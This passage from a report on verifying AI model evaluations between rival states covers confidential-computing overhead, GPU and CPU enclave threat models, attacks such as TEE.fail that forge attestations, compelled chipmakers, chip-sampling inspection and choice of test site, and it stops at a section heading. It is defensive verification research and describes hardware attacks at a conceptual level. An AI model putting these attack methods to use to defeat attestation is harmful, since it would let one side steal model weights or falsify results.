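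| Source | Hardware | Cost of protection when the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 35–39% lower throughput with standard software, under 1% with modified software |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5% lower on four, about 3% on eight |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | 13–27% lower throughput |
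| Tinfoil | Blackwell | About 1–30% more delay per word fragment, over 100% with few simultaneous requests |

NVIDIA claims 98% of normal speed in its headline, but only two of the 14 throughput results in its table reach that level. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5% for the H100, but they took that figure from NVIDIA rather than measuring it themselves.

Much of the spread comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed under protection, while communication with the GPU gets slower. Each time the CPU hands the GPU a piece of work, encryption adds about 12 microseconds:

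extra time per step ≈ number of hand-offs per step × 12 µs

With one common program, the CPU sent work to the GPU about 185 times per step, which added a delay of roughly 2.2 milliseconds. This is close to the measured difference of 2.3 milliseconds, since a step took 6.8 milliseconds with protection and 4.5 without. Software that bundles these transfers avoids most of the delay. Another large loss, the 35–39% in the table, came from the GPU waiting while the CPU read back each result, and a software change removed that too.

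Using several GPUs reduces speed further, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it. Eight B200s lost about 14% of their speed when the model wrote short answers of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 1% at 2,048 tokens. A multiple-choice test would therefore lose more speed than a long programming task. Loading is also much slower, since data enters a protected GPU at about a fifteenth of the normal rate. At the rates Asad and Grunseid measured, filling one B200's memory would take just under a minute instead of about four seconds. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the enclave takes.

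None of this should stop A and B. A test that takes 14 hours instead of 10 is an inconvenience, and reaching agreement in the pilots took far longer than the computation. Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A slower machine can still distort the score on a test with a time limit, because a model given one hour to break into a network gets less done. B should therefore set its limits in steps or tokens, and A should insist on it.

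### From one GPU to whole racks

NVIDIA's confidential mode at first covered only one GPU, and this was still the usual limit when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory holds at most 80 billion one-byte weights, far too few for a frontier model.

By August 2025, a confidential virtual machine could use either a single GPU (Hopper or Blackwell) with full protection or eight Hopper GPUs together, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). The eight-GPU mode did not encrypt data travelling between the GPUs, so someone who could tap those links could see parts of A's model.

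Blackwell has since closed that gap. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted links, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements on eight B200s confirm that it works. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have almost 1.5 terabytes. That is enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, with some memory left over for running it, but not at two bytes each.

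Support for whole racks is less well documented. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on the GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents its next generation, Rubin, as a way for frontier developers to scale securely. Both are marketing pages, and the measurements above cover at most eight GPUs.

Trask and colleagues expect models with several trillion weights to need clusters of many confidential machines. Confidential mode blocks the fast, direct exchange of data between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to pass through both machines' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid expect a new hardware standard to remove this detour, but their machines did not yet support it. Larger clusters may also leak more information. After the 2024 trial, the OpenMined team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model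 is built, even if the messages stay encrypted.

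## Whether present chips withstand a state attacker

At every step of a double-blind test, A and B rely on hardware that one of them may have had in its own building for months. The companies that make this hardware publish which attacks it is meant to stop. They write these lists with cloud customers in mind and exclude much of what a state could do to a machine it holds.

### What the makers promise

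*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper, describes NVIDIA's threat model and sets three goals for the confidential mode. The machine's owner should be unable to read a customer's code and data, alter them, or get at them through "basic physical attacks". The paper's example of such an attack is an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between two components to record the signals passing through. Interposers on the PCIe link, which connects the CPU to the GPU, and on DDR memory, the CPU's main memory, should not leak anything.

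The paper excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" from its scope. Denial of service includes cutting the power, which no chip can prevent. The paper does not define "sophisticated". Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, give the example of opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

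The confidential mode also blocks much of what an operator could do without opening the case. It turns off the GPU's debugging port and performance counters, and it limits the remote-management controller to basic readings of the card's health. NVIDIA also offers a developer variant that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. The side that does not own the machine should insist on proof that it is not running the developer variant, because the counters could reveal information about the test.

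NVIDIA's goal for DDR memory depends on Intel and AMD, which make the CPUs in these machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of data in the CPU's memory to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". Intel's security notice of 28 October 2025, titled *TEE.fail*, repeats that physical interposers on memory are out of scope. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in their paper, also titled *TEE.fail*, that AMD takes the same position. Neither CPU maker therefore promises the protection that NVIDIA names as a goal, and anyone who reads only NVIDIA's paper will think the machine is safer than it is.

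Chuang and colleagues explain that the exclusion arises because makers design server enclaves for data centres and count on the operator for physical security. That is reasonable when a bank rents machines from a large cloud company, but in a test between A and B, the operator may be the attacker.

### Which links the encryption covers

When a model produces an answer, its weights pass through several places, and the encryption does not cover all of them. The table follows Nertney and Mandakolathur, except for the GPU memory row, which comes from *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights inside that memory.

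| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted, only access control | Not encrypted, only access control |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |

NVIDIA's paper covers no chips after Blackwell. A and B would need a document at least as specific before relying on the next generation, Rubin.

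Sources disagree about whether the links between Hopper GPUs are encrypted. *CloakLM* says they are. NVIDIA's first white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), gave the same impression by naming these links as a place where someone might listen in and saying that anything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. The 2025 edition keeps that general sentence but states a few pages earlier that traffic between Hopper GPUs "remains unencrypted", which is more credible because it is specific. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA presentation that gives performance as the reason for not encrypting this traffic.

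Tinfoil reports a test in which the think tank Pour Demain ran a model with about 744 billion weights on eight H200s, with tools attached for inspecting its internals. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so by NVIDIA's account the data travelling between those GPUs was not encrypted. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed models from data sent over unencrypted connections inside a computer. A should therefore refuse to spread a secret model across several Hopper GPUs in a building it does not control.

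The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory because, according to *CloakLM*, encrypting them would slow down every calculation too much. But this memory shares a package with the processor, and an attacker has to open the package to reach it. Researchers have instead broken into the CPU's memory, which is encrypted but much easier to reach because it comes in separate modules that plug into the motherboard.

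The two kinds of encryption also differ in strength. On the link to the GPU, NVIDIA combines the key *k* with a counter *i* that rises with every message *m*:

*c* = *E*(*k*, *i*, *m*)

If the CPU sends the same message twice, the encrypted versions look unrelated. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it unacceptable for a repeated message to look the same each time, because a listener could learn from the repetition. The receiver also keeps its own count of messages, so it rejects an old message that someone records and resends.

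Intel's server CPUs encrypt their memory in just that way. They combine the key with the memory address *a*, which does not change between one use and the next:

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*)

The same value stored at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who recognises repeats can work out some of the values without breaking the cipher. Chuang and colleagues call this scheme a step back from Intel's earlier enclaves on ordinary PCs. Intel gave up the stronger scheme to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The change also removed protection against tampering and replay.

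### TEE.fail and the attacks on memory

Chuang and colleagues published their attack in October 2025 and presented it as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and the owner of a data centre has both.

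With this equipment the team extracted a key from a machine that had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. The key lets its holder sign attestations as an Intel server, so the team could produce valid-looking reports for computers with no protection.

They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU jobs unprotected, by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. According to Asad and Grunseid, a complete attestation combines a report from the CPU with one from the GPU. The GPU's report shows that it came from a genuine NVIDIA chip, but confirming that the chip is in the same machine requires trustworthy software in the CPU's enclave. A forged CPU report removes that assurance.

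AMD's newest server chips, the Zen 5 generation, hide encrypted memory from the operator's software but not from someone tapping the memory wires. The team also extracted signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. The researchers believe their results apply to nearly all server enclaves on the market.

Suppose A hosts the test. Months earlier, A extracts a key from one of its own Intel servers. On the day of the test, B sends a fresh random number, and A uses the key on an ordinary computer to sign that number together with the hashes B expects. The signature, number and hashes all pass B's checks, so B sends its questions over an encrypted connection to a machine A can read. If B hosts the test, B can do the same to A and obtain A's model weights. Intel could revoke a key it knew was stolen, but a state would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

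The poster reports stolen keys but no model copied out of memory. This is little comfort for A and B, because the victim of a forged attestation sends its secrets to the attacker voluntarily.

One of the team's targets was Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million. It gave all its enclaves the same master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the entire network. If all the machines in a cluster likewise shared one key to A's weights, an attacker would need to break into only the easiest one.

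Intel replied that TEE.fail does not change its position on physical attacks. It told the researchers that a microcode update (a patch to the CPU's built-in instructions) cannot change the memory encryption, so chips already in service will keep the weakness. Some affected services now check a machine's location or accept only CPUs on an approved list, but these measures help only if the site housing the machine is trustworthy.

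Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers. Both targeted Intel's SGX enclaves on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. In its notice, Intel gives no costs for either attack and treats both as out of scope. TEE.fail extends WireTap to the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6, which use newer memory.

RAND counts confidential computing among its SL4 measures. But an attack that hobbyists can afford belongs at the bottom of RAND's scale, and Thiergart and colleagues assume a budget a million times larger for a top-priority state operation. An enclave on a current server CPU should offer very little protection against someone who has physical possession of the machine.

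### Attacks through software

An operator may be able to attack the machine without opening it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The secret is fixed in the hardware, so a chip whose secret has been extracted can presumably always pass as fully updated. A and B could refuse to use Milan, which is two generations older than Zen 5. The paper also notes that AMD has introduced only selective countermeasures against the earlier attacks on memory.

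This is the latest of many such weaknesses. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on weaknesses in AMD's confidential virtual machines and four on Intel's, published between 2022 and 2026. Chipmakers can usually fix these flaws with an update, but a state that finds one first will not report it.

*GPUBreach* (May 2026) shows that software can also attack GPU memory. A program running on the same GPU as its victim recovered the victim's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The experiment used desktop and workstation GPUs. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, a whole GPU belongs to one virtual machine, so an outsider would have to break into that virtual machine before running a program on the GPU.

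B's test code, however, runs inside the chip's protected environment, so the chip would not stop it from attacking the memory. A has to catch any such attempt when it reviews the code.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | The machine itself and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations, a borrowed NVIDIA attestation, keys from an AMD virtual machine |
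| WireTap, Battering RAM | The machine itself | Not given in Intel's notice | Attacks on SGX enclaves in older Xeon servers |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software only | No special equipment | The secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan |
| *GPUBreach* | A program on the same GPU | No special equipment | Another program's private key in 4.4% of attempts, outside confidential mode |

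### What outsiders cannot check

The GPU has had less public scrutiny than the CPU, partly because NVIDIA publishes so little about how its confidential mode works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to work out how the mode operates on the H100. They read NVIDIA's patents, modified the open parts of its driver to record what passed through, and examined the memory that the CPU and GPU share. They assumed an attacker who, like a hostile operator, can watch and alter traffic to the GPU, replace its firmware or pull out the card.

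The leaks they found concern the traffic around the data. They did not recover a model's weights or a user's questions.

- **Commands.** The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the labelling readable. An operator can follow the commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them.
- **Timing.** Large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, so an operator with a clock could estimate their size.
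- **Erasure.** When the GPU wipes its memory, an operator can watch the process and tamper with the signal that reports its completion, although not with the wiping commands themselves. A would want to know about this at the end of a test, when its weights are supposed to disappear.
- **Registers.** The team read more than four million locations through which a host normally controls the GPU. The confidential mode blanks out almost all of them, but 1,042 still return a value, and NVIDIA has not published what they all contain.

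B would worry most about dropped or repeated commands. In principle, A could use them to disrupt the model's work and lower its score without changing any software that the attestation covers. Gu and colleagues describe a partial loss of integrity but do not report a working attack of this kind.

The largest gap is in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA moves the weights and the user's data into the GPU, which is the path that matters most to A and B. Its central parts are closed-source, so the team could not verify its secrecy or integrity and marked both as unknown. They could see CUDA fetching encryption keys and worked out what it ought to encrypt, but they label that inference speculation.

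Even careful outsiders have trouble establishing basic facts about how NVIDIA's GPUs work. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different processors inside the GPU as the one that produces the attestation. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted area. Customers also depend on NVIDIA for the reference hashes they use to check the attestation report. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys every copy of a GPU's private key outside the chip during manufacture, but customers have to trust that it does.

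The study covers only one GPU at a time, on two driver versions that NVIDIA has since replaced. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA, and newer drivers already use separate keys for wiping memory. In February 2026, Linux gained its first support for encrypting the link to the GPU in hardware, which should eventually leave the driver fewer pieces of data to protect individually. Neither change addresses the weakness in CPU memory.

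A and B could avoid NVIDIA's closed parts by running the model on CPUs, and Chrapek and colleagues write that CPU enclaves can be more secure than GPU ones. But the weights would then stay in the memory that TEE.fail attacks. The model would also run more slowly. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests, a model with 70 billion weights needed two CPUs and still produced text more slowly than a person reads, and a frontier model is many times larger.

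### Whether the hardware is "production-ready"

Researchers disagree about how mature confidential computing is. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes it as already "production-ready" as a foundation, but says the layer that would let evaluators examine a model's internals still has to be built and tested. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the technology was "not production-ready yet", though very close.

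The two papers differ mainly in the attackers they assume, though hardware has also improved since 2024. The ICML paper starts from companies that deny evaluators deeper access for fear of exposing trade secrets, so the attacker is an evaluator who works through a controlled interface and never touches the machine. Scher and Thiergart assume a state with ample resources that wants to defeat the check. A chip can therefore be secure enough against the evaluator without being able to withstand the state.

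OpenMined's Gemini trial ran in the friendlier setting, on Google's own cloud. Other research explicitly assumes such a setting. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about how someone trained or ran a model, assumes the H100 is trustworthy and excludes attacks that use interposers or swapped GPUs. These assumptions are sensible for a company with a reliable cloud provider, but A and B would need to replace them with evidence.

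TEE.fail, published eleven months after Scher and Thiergart's report, answers part of the question they left open about existing chips. An attacker who has the machine can defeat the server CPUs now on sale, and the GPU depends on those CPUs for its attestation. The chips have held up better against attackers who don't open the case. Flaws still appear regularly, but manufacturers fix most of them.

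| Attacker's position | What the chip protects | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no control over the machine | Weights and questions in memory and on the links | Bugs in the software that both sides approved |
| Operator, working through software | The same, as long as nobody knows an unpatched flaw | Command labels and timing on the H100, the attestation secret on EPYC Milan, and the power to stop the test |
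| Physical possession, with probes on the circuit board | The links to the GPU, if the enclave is genuine | CPU memory and attestation, plus the links between Hopper GPUs |
| Physical possession, with the chip package open | Nothing that the makers guarantee | Possibly the weights in GPU memory and the GPU's own signing key |

A state differs most from a hobbyist in the last row. The risk of destroying the chip would deter a thief who has only one, but a state with a large data centre can ruin dozens while it practises. If the state obtained the private key of a single GPU, it could probably forge NVIDIA's reports much as Chuang and colleagues forged Intel's. No work discussed here demonstrates this on an H100 or a Blackwell chip, though a state that had done so would probably not publish it.

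### Tests that would raise confidence

The most useful public test would be to repeat TEE.fail on a CPU that varies its memory encryption with each write, as NVIDIA does on the link to the GPU, and that detects tampering and replay. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for large amounts of memory still needs research. Until someone has built such a CPU and outsiders have attacked it, A and B should assume that whoever holds the machine can forge its attestation.

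NVIDIA could also allow a detailed independent review. Google's security teams published reviews of AMD's secure processor in 2022 and Intel's confidential virtual machines in 2023. Gu and colleagues cite both but name no equivalent for an NVIDIA GPU. Such a review would have to cover CUDA, the GPU's firmware and the 1,042 readable registers. NVIDIA may be unwilling to show its source code to two rival governments at once, and a review that only one attended would not convince the other.

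Formal certificates would be of limited help. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper leaves them out. Two established schemes test resistance to physical attack: FIPS 140-3, a North American standard for cryptographic equipment, and the Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use for products such as smart cards. At the highest levels of both, testers try to break into the device. But a certificate often covers a single component, and an AI server contains many. A certificate is also only as trustworthy as the laboratory that issued it, which B may regard as an arm of A's government.

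A and B could instead attack the hardware before they agree to use it. Each would buy the same model of server, give a team several months with it, and report whether the team had obtained a key or read protected memory. A reported success would show that this type of server can be compromised, but a reported failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because a team that broke in would have good reason to deny it.

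## Trusting hardware made under one side's jurisdiction

TEE.fail works only for someone who can open the machine. The chip's maker has easier ways to cheat, because it controls the certificates behind every attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their double-blind procedure depends on the maker. They write that cheating is still possible with an enclave, but the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude. Users are safe as long as those two have too little to gain from colluding.

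A company using a cloud service can reasonably trust the hardware maker not to help the cloud operator spy on it, because the maker would risk its sales to everyone else. But if state A has jurisdiction over both the maker and the operator, it may be able to order them to help it spy on state B and keep quiet, even if neither company has a motive of its own. A's laws may not permit such an order, but B can hardly rely on that, since A could also persuade the companies in private.

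Intel, AMD and Nvidia made the processors used in the pilots and attacks described so far, and all three are American companies. If China tested an American model on these processors in Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the developer, the cloud operator and the chip makers would all be under US jurisdiction.

### What a compelled maker could do

The easiest way for A to cheat is to order the maker to issue a false certificate for a key that A keeps on an ordinary computer. That key works as well as one stolen through TEE.fail, and A does not have to break into anything. The false certificate leaves no trace in the hardware, so B would not detect it even by taking apart every chip at the test site.

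The maker could also sign altered firmware, the low-level software that a chip runs first. Every customer normally gets the same firmware, but a compelled maker could give the altered version to just one data centre. The attestation includes the firmware's version number so that B can reject outdated versions, but the maker assigns those numbers and could give the altered version the current one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that firmware produces the report on itself when a chip starts, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. To rule that out, B might have to open the chip and read the firmware directly from its memory.

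A function hidden in the circuits would take the most preparation, because the maker has to add it before production. It could lie idle until a particular input arrives and then leak a key. No software update can remove it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They note that research on hardware tampering often considers only tampering by the factory or the assembly company. If B distrusts the designer too, it has to check both that the chip matches its design and that the design contains no hidden functions.

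A genuine certificate shows who made a chip, but not who has handled it since, and other people can tamper with it after it leaves the factory. Smuggling cases show how poorly AI servers are tracked. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man in October 2026 for allegedly sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore.

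### The dispute over the H20

China has already raised such doubts about a chip on the market. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia had developed to comply with US export limits. The regulator claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Its statement cited unnamed American AI experts, according to The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*.

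Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such features would help hackers, citing the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The risk of hacking gives Nvidia a good reason not to want a backdoor. The denial may well be true, but it comes from the company whose word is in doubt, and it would not prevent Nvidia from obeying a later government order.

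The regulator also cited the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 that would require chipmakers to check where their exported chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres.

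A House committee approved a bill requiring location checks in March 2026, according to El Español. That month, the chip industry's US trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

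Without waiting for the law, Nvidia had built a location check by December 2025 as optional software that uses the confidential-computing functions of its newest chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, for audits by the US Commerce Department (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). In its reply to the backdoor claims, Nvidia had distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls, but the software is no longer optional for those cloud providers.

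This shows a maker extending what its chips report, under pressure from its government, using the same functions that a double-blind test relies on. It does not show that the H20 had a backdoor, and a location check does not read anyone's weights or questions. According to Infobae, the current Act could be used only to locate chips, not to disable them. But Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, which might let Washington stop a test by withholding the licence.

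China has itself been restricting Nvidia's chips. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that in January 2026 China limited purchases of the H200 to special circumstances such as university research, possibly in part for security reasons. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), relaying another outlet, adds that China banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025. If so, a Chinese government site could not use Nvidia hardware without an exception.

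Nvidia still shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in a single quarter of 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* reports that the H200 was the most powerful Nvidia chip available to Chinese companies in May. A site in China would therefore have trouble getting Blackwell chips, which, unlike the H200, encrypt the links between GPUs.

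### Why Chinese chips would not settle the matter

China could propose its own hardware instead. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, but don't say which Huawei has done. They expect existing versions to be hackable and make no exception for any maker.

An AI chip also works alongside a host processor. If Huawei's chip relied on a processor from Intel or AMD for part of its attestation, an American company would still control part of the root of trust. To avoid that, China would need a domestic processor with its own confidential mode and certificates.

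If the tests ran on Huawei hardware, the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei that China has about Nvidia. China's government could ask Huawei for a false certificate, altered firmware or a hidden circuit, and American inspectors would be no better able to detect these than Chinese inspectors are with Nvidia hardware. But the two countries face different risks. When China tests an American model on American hardware, it could reveal its test questions and get a false result. If the model ran on Chinese hardware, China could steal its weights and keep using them long after the test.

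### Sharing keys and opening designs

A and B could limit the maker's power by accepting a chip's certificate only if both states had countersigned it. This needs no new hardware, because A and B can list the public keys of the chips they have bought for the test and accept no others. They would reject a false certificate issued later because its key would not be on the list. The list would not help if the maker had kept a copy of a chip's private key during manufacture, so both sides would want to watch the keys being created.

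Firmware is harder because chips, which now accept the maker's signature alone, would have to require two. Either side could then block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Baker and colleagues also recommend a way to revoke stolen keys, but this helps only once someone has noticed the theft.

Open designs would let both sides look for hidden functions before any chip is made. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that rival states either develop the crucial parts together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. The rewards would have to be large. According to Baker and colleagues, even companies that offer such rewards rarely pay more than $100,000 for a hardware flaw, and Nvidia had no reward programme when they wrote.

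Publishing the design of only a chip's security part is not enough, because the rest of the chip could bypass it. But publishing the whole design would expose the trade secrets of Nvidia and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates production of the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from the companies and their governments. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI-chip know-how. But this is unlikely to reassure a company whose other competitors don't have it yet.

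### Taking chips apart

Even if the design is published, B has to confirm that the finished chips match it. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Chip companies already use such methods in failure investigations and legal disputes. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, with details measured in nanometres. Baker and colleagues propose saving time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer, or by scanning only the security module. But they note that Nvidia's AI chips have no separate module reserved for security.

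Harack and colleagues are less sure that laboratories could reconstruct the whole design of such a chip. They know of no way to do this without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. A and B can therefore inspect only a sample and must infer from it whether the other chips are clean.

If a share *p* of all chips is altered and B inspects *n* chips chosen at random from a large supply, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

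*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered and B inspects 300, B has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the destroyed chips would cost $9 million, which a state can afford. The laboratory work would cost extra.

The attacker also needs an altered chip to end up in the test machine. If A and B choose those chips at random too, the odds look like this:

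| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that a machine with 8 GPUs contains one | Chance that a rack with 72 GPUs contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 8% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.8% | 7% |

An attacker would probably have to alter many chips to get one into a small test machine, and inspecting a sample of chips would then probably reveal the tampering. Harack and colleagues warn that sampling fails if a single altered chip is enough to break into a whole cluster. If one chip in 10,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an altered chip, while a large data centre's cluster will almost certainly contain one. A test machine with eight randomly chosen chips would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one.

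These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration it sees. If it misses half of them, with each miss independent of the others, B needs about 600 chips for the same confidence. If it does not know what to look for, no sample is large enough. Comparing chips with one another does not reveal a function that the maker put into all of them, because they will all look the same.

The attacker must also have no influence over which chips B inspects. A and B can make a fair draw from a numbered batch of, say, 10,000:

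1. Each side secretly picks a random number and sends the other its hash, so that neither can change its number later.
2. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. The secret numbers must be long enough that nobody can guess them from the hash.
3. They add the numbers, divide by 10,000 and use the remainder to select a chip. They repeat this until they have enough chips, drawing again if a number comes up twice.

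Neither side can influence which chips are drawn, but the maker may have tampered with the whole batch beforehand. A chip sold mainly in one country is a particularly bad choice. Nvidia designed the H20 around the export rules for China, so a hidden function in every H20 would have done little harm to American customers, and buying chips at random in other countries would not have revealed it. A and B would do better to choose a chip model that the maker sells worldwide, including to its own government. The maker could still tamper with a single shipment, so the buyers should not reveal in advance what the chips are for.

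## Choosing a site and safeguards when the chip is not enough

TEE.fail needs physical access, so a vulnerable machine may still be good enough if it is in a building where guards whom both A and B trust can keep attackers away from it.

### Five places to run the test

B could test the model through A's online service, send inspectors to A's data centre, or receive the weights and run them in its own country. A and B could also rent confidential machines from a cloud company in a third country. The most ambitious option is a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides believe will not leak their secrets or falsify results.

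| Arrangement | Who could steal what | Who could falsify the result | How soon it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to A's service | A can read the questions. B can train an imitation on the model's answers | A, by connecting B to another model. B, by misreporting the answers | Now |
| Inspectors at A's site | A can copy the questions from machines in its building. B's staff can remember what they see | A, by tampering with the machines before or during the visit | Months, mainly to agree on rules for people and equipment |
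| Weights sent to B | B can copy the weights | B, by altering the model or the score | Now, if A accepts losing the weights |
| Third country's cloud | The cloud operator or its government can steal from both sides | The operator, alone or together with A or B | Months for a model that fits in one machine, longer for a cluster |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Either side, if it gets past the joint guards. The host state, if it seizes the site | Anyone who gets past the joint guards | Several years of serious work |

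The times are rough estimates, since rival states have yet to try any of this with unpublished weights. They also leave out the diplomacy.

The best site depends partly on whose secrets are worth more. Harack and colleagues give the example of a military model that has to meet fairly ordinary rules. A has a lot to lose, while B's test contains little that A could not guess, so both might accept A's site if B can rule out a rigged machine. In a test for knowledge of biological weapons, B's questions are dangerous too, so B would find A's site much harder to accept.

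Inspectors can notice things that an automated test misses. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine secret source code in tightly controlled rooms. But inspectors remember what they see and could reveal it later. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector could pass on only a single bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Afterwards, the inspector might accept a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI company. Isolating the inspector for years, the most extreme option, seems unworkable to them in most cases.

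### A data centre that both sides control

In the design Harack and colleagues describe, nothing enters or leaves the building unless A and B both agree. They think a neutral host country may be one of the best options. The site could also stand in A with B's guards at the door, much as states defend their own embassies abroad. But A could still storm the building, hold up people and equipment on their way in, and listen for signals coming out. A neutral host would have less reason to do these things, though it would have to keep out every other country's intelligence services.

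A could send its encrypted weights on a drive and deliver the key separately, locked so that only one machine at the site can open it. If the agreement collapsed while the weights were there, the host might seize them. Harack and colleagues therefore expect that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device at the site that can store data. That right would also let A end a test that was going badly, so the agreement would have to say how B may treat a sudden wipe. Using several sites in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

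Air-gapping the site, or cutting it off from all outside networks, protects the secrets but makes the site harder to watch. If B's cameras cannot send pictures out of the site, B has to trust whoever views the pictures inside. A wired site avoids this by allowing a few agreed kinds of outgoing data, but each kind could leak secrets.

Harack and colleagues think construction could begin at once. The obstacle is a set of security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and mutual inspection makes them harder. They judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Several of their proposals depend on a neutral site, which they acknowledge may be infeasible.

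### Proving where a machine stands

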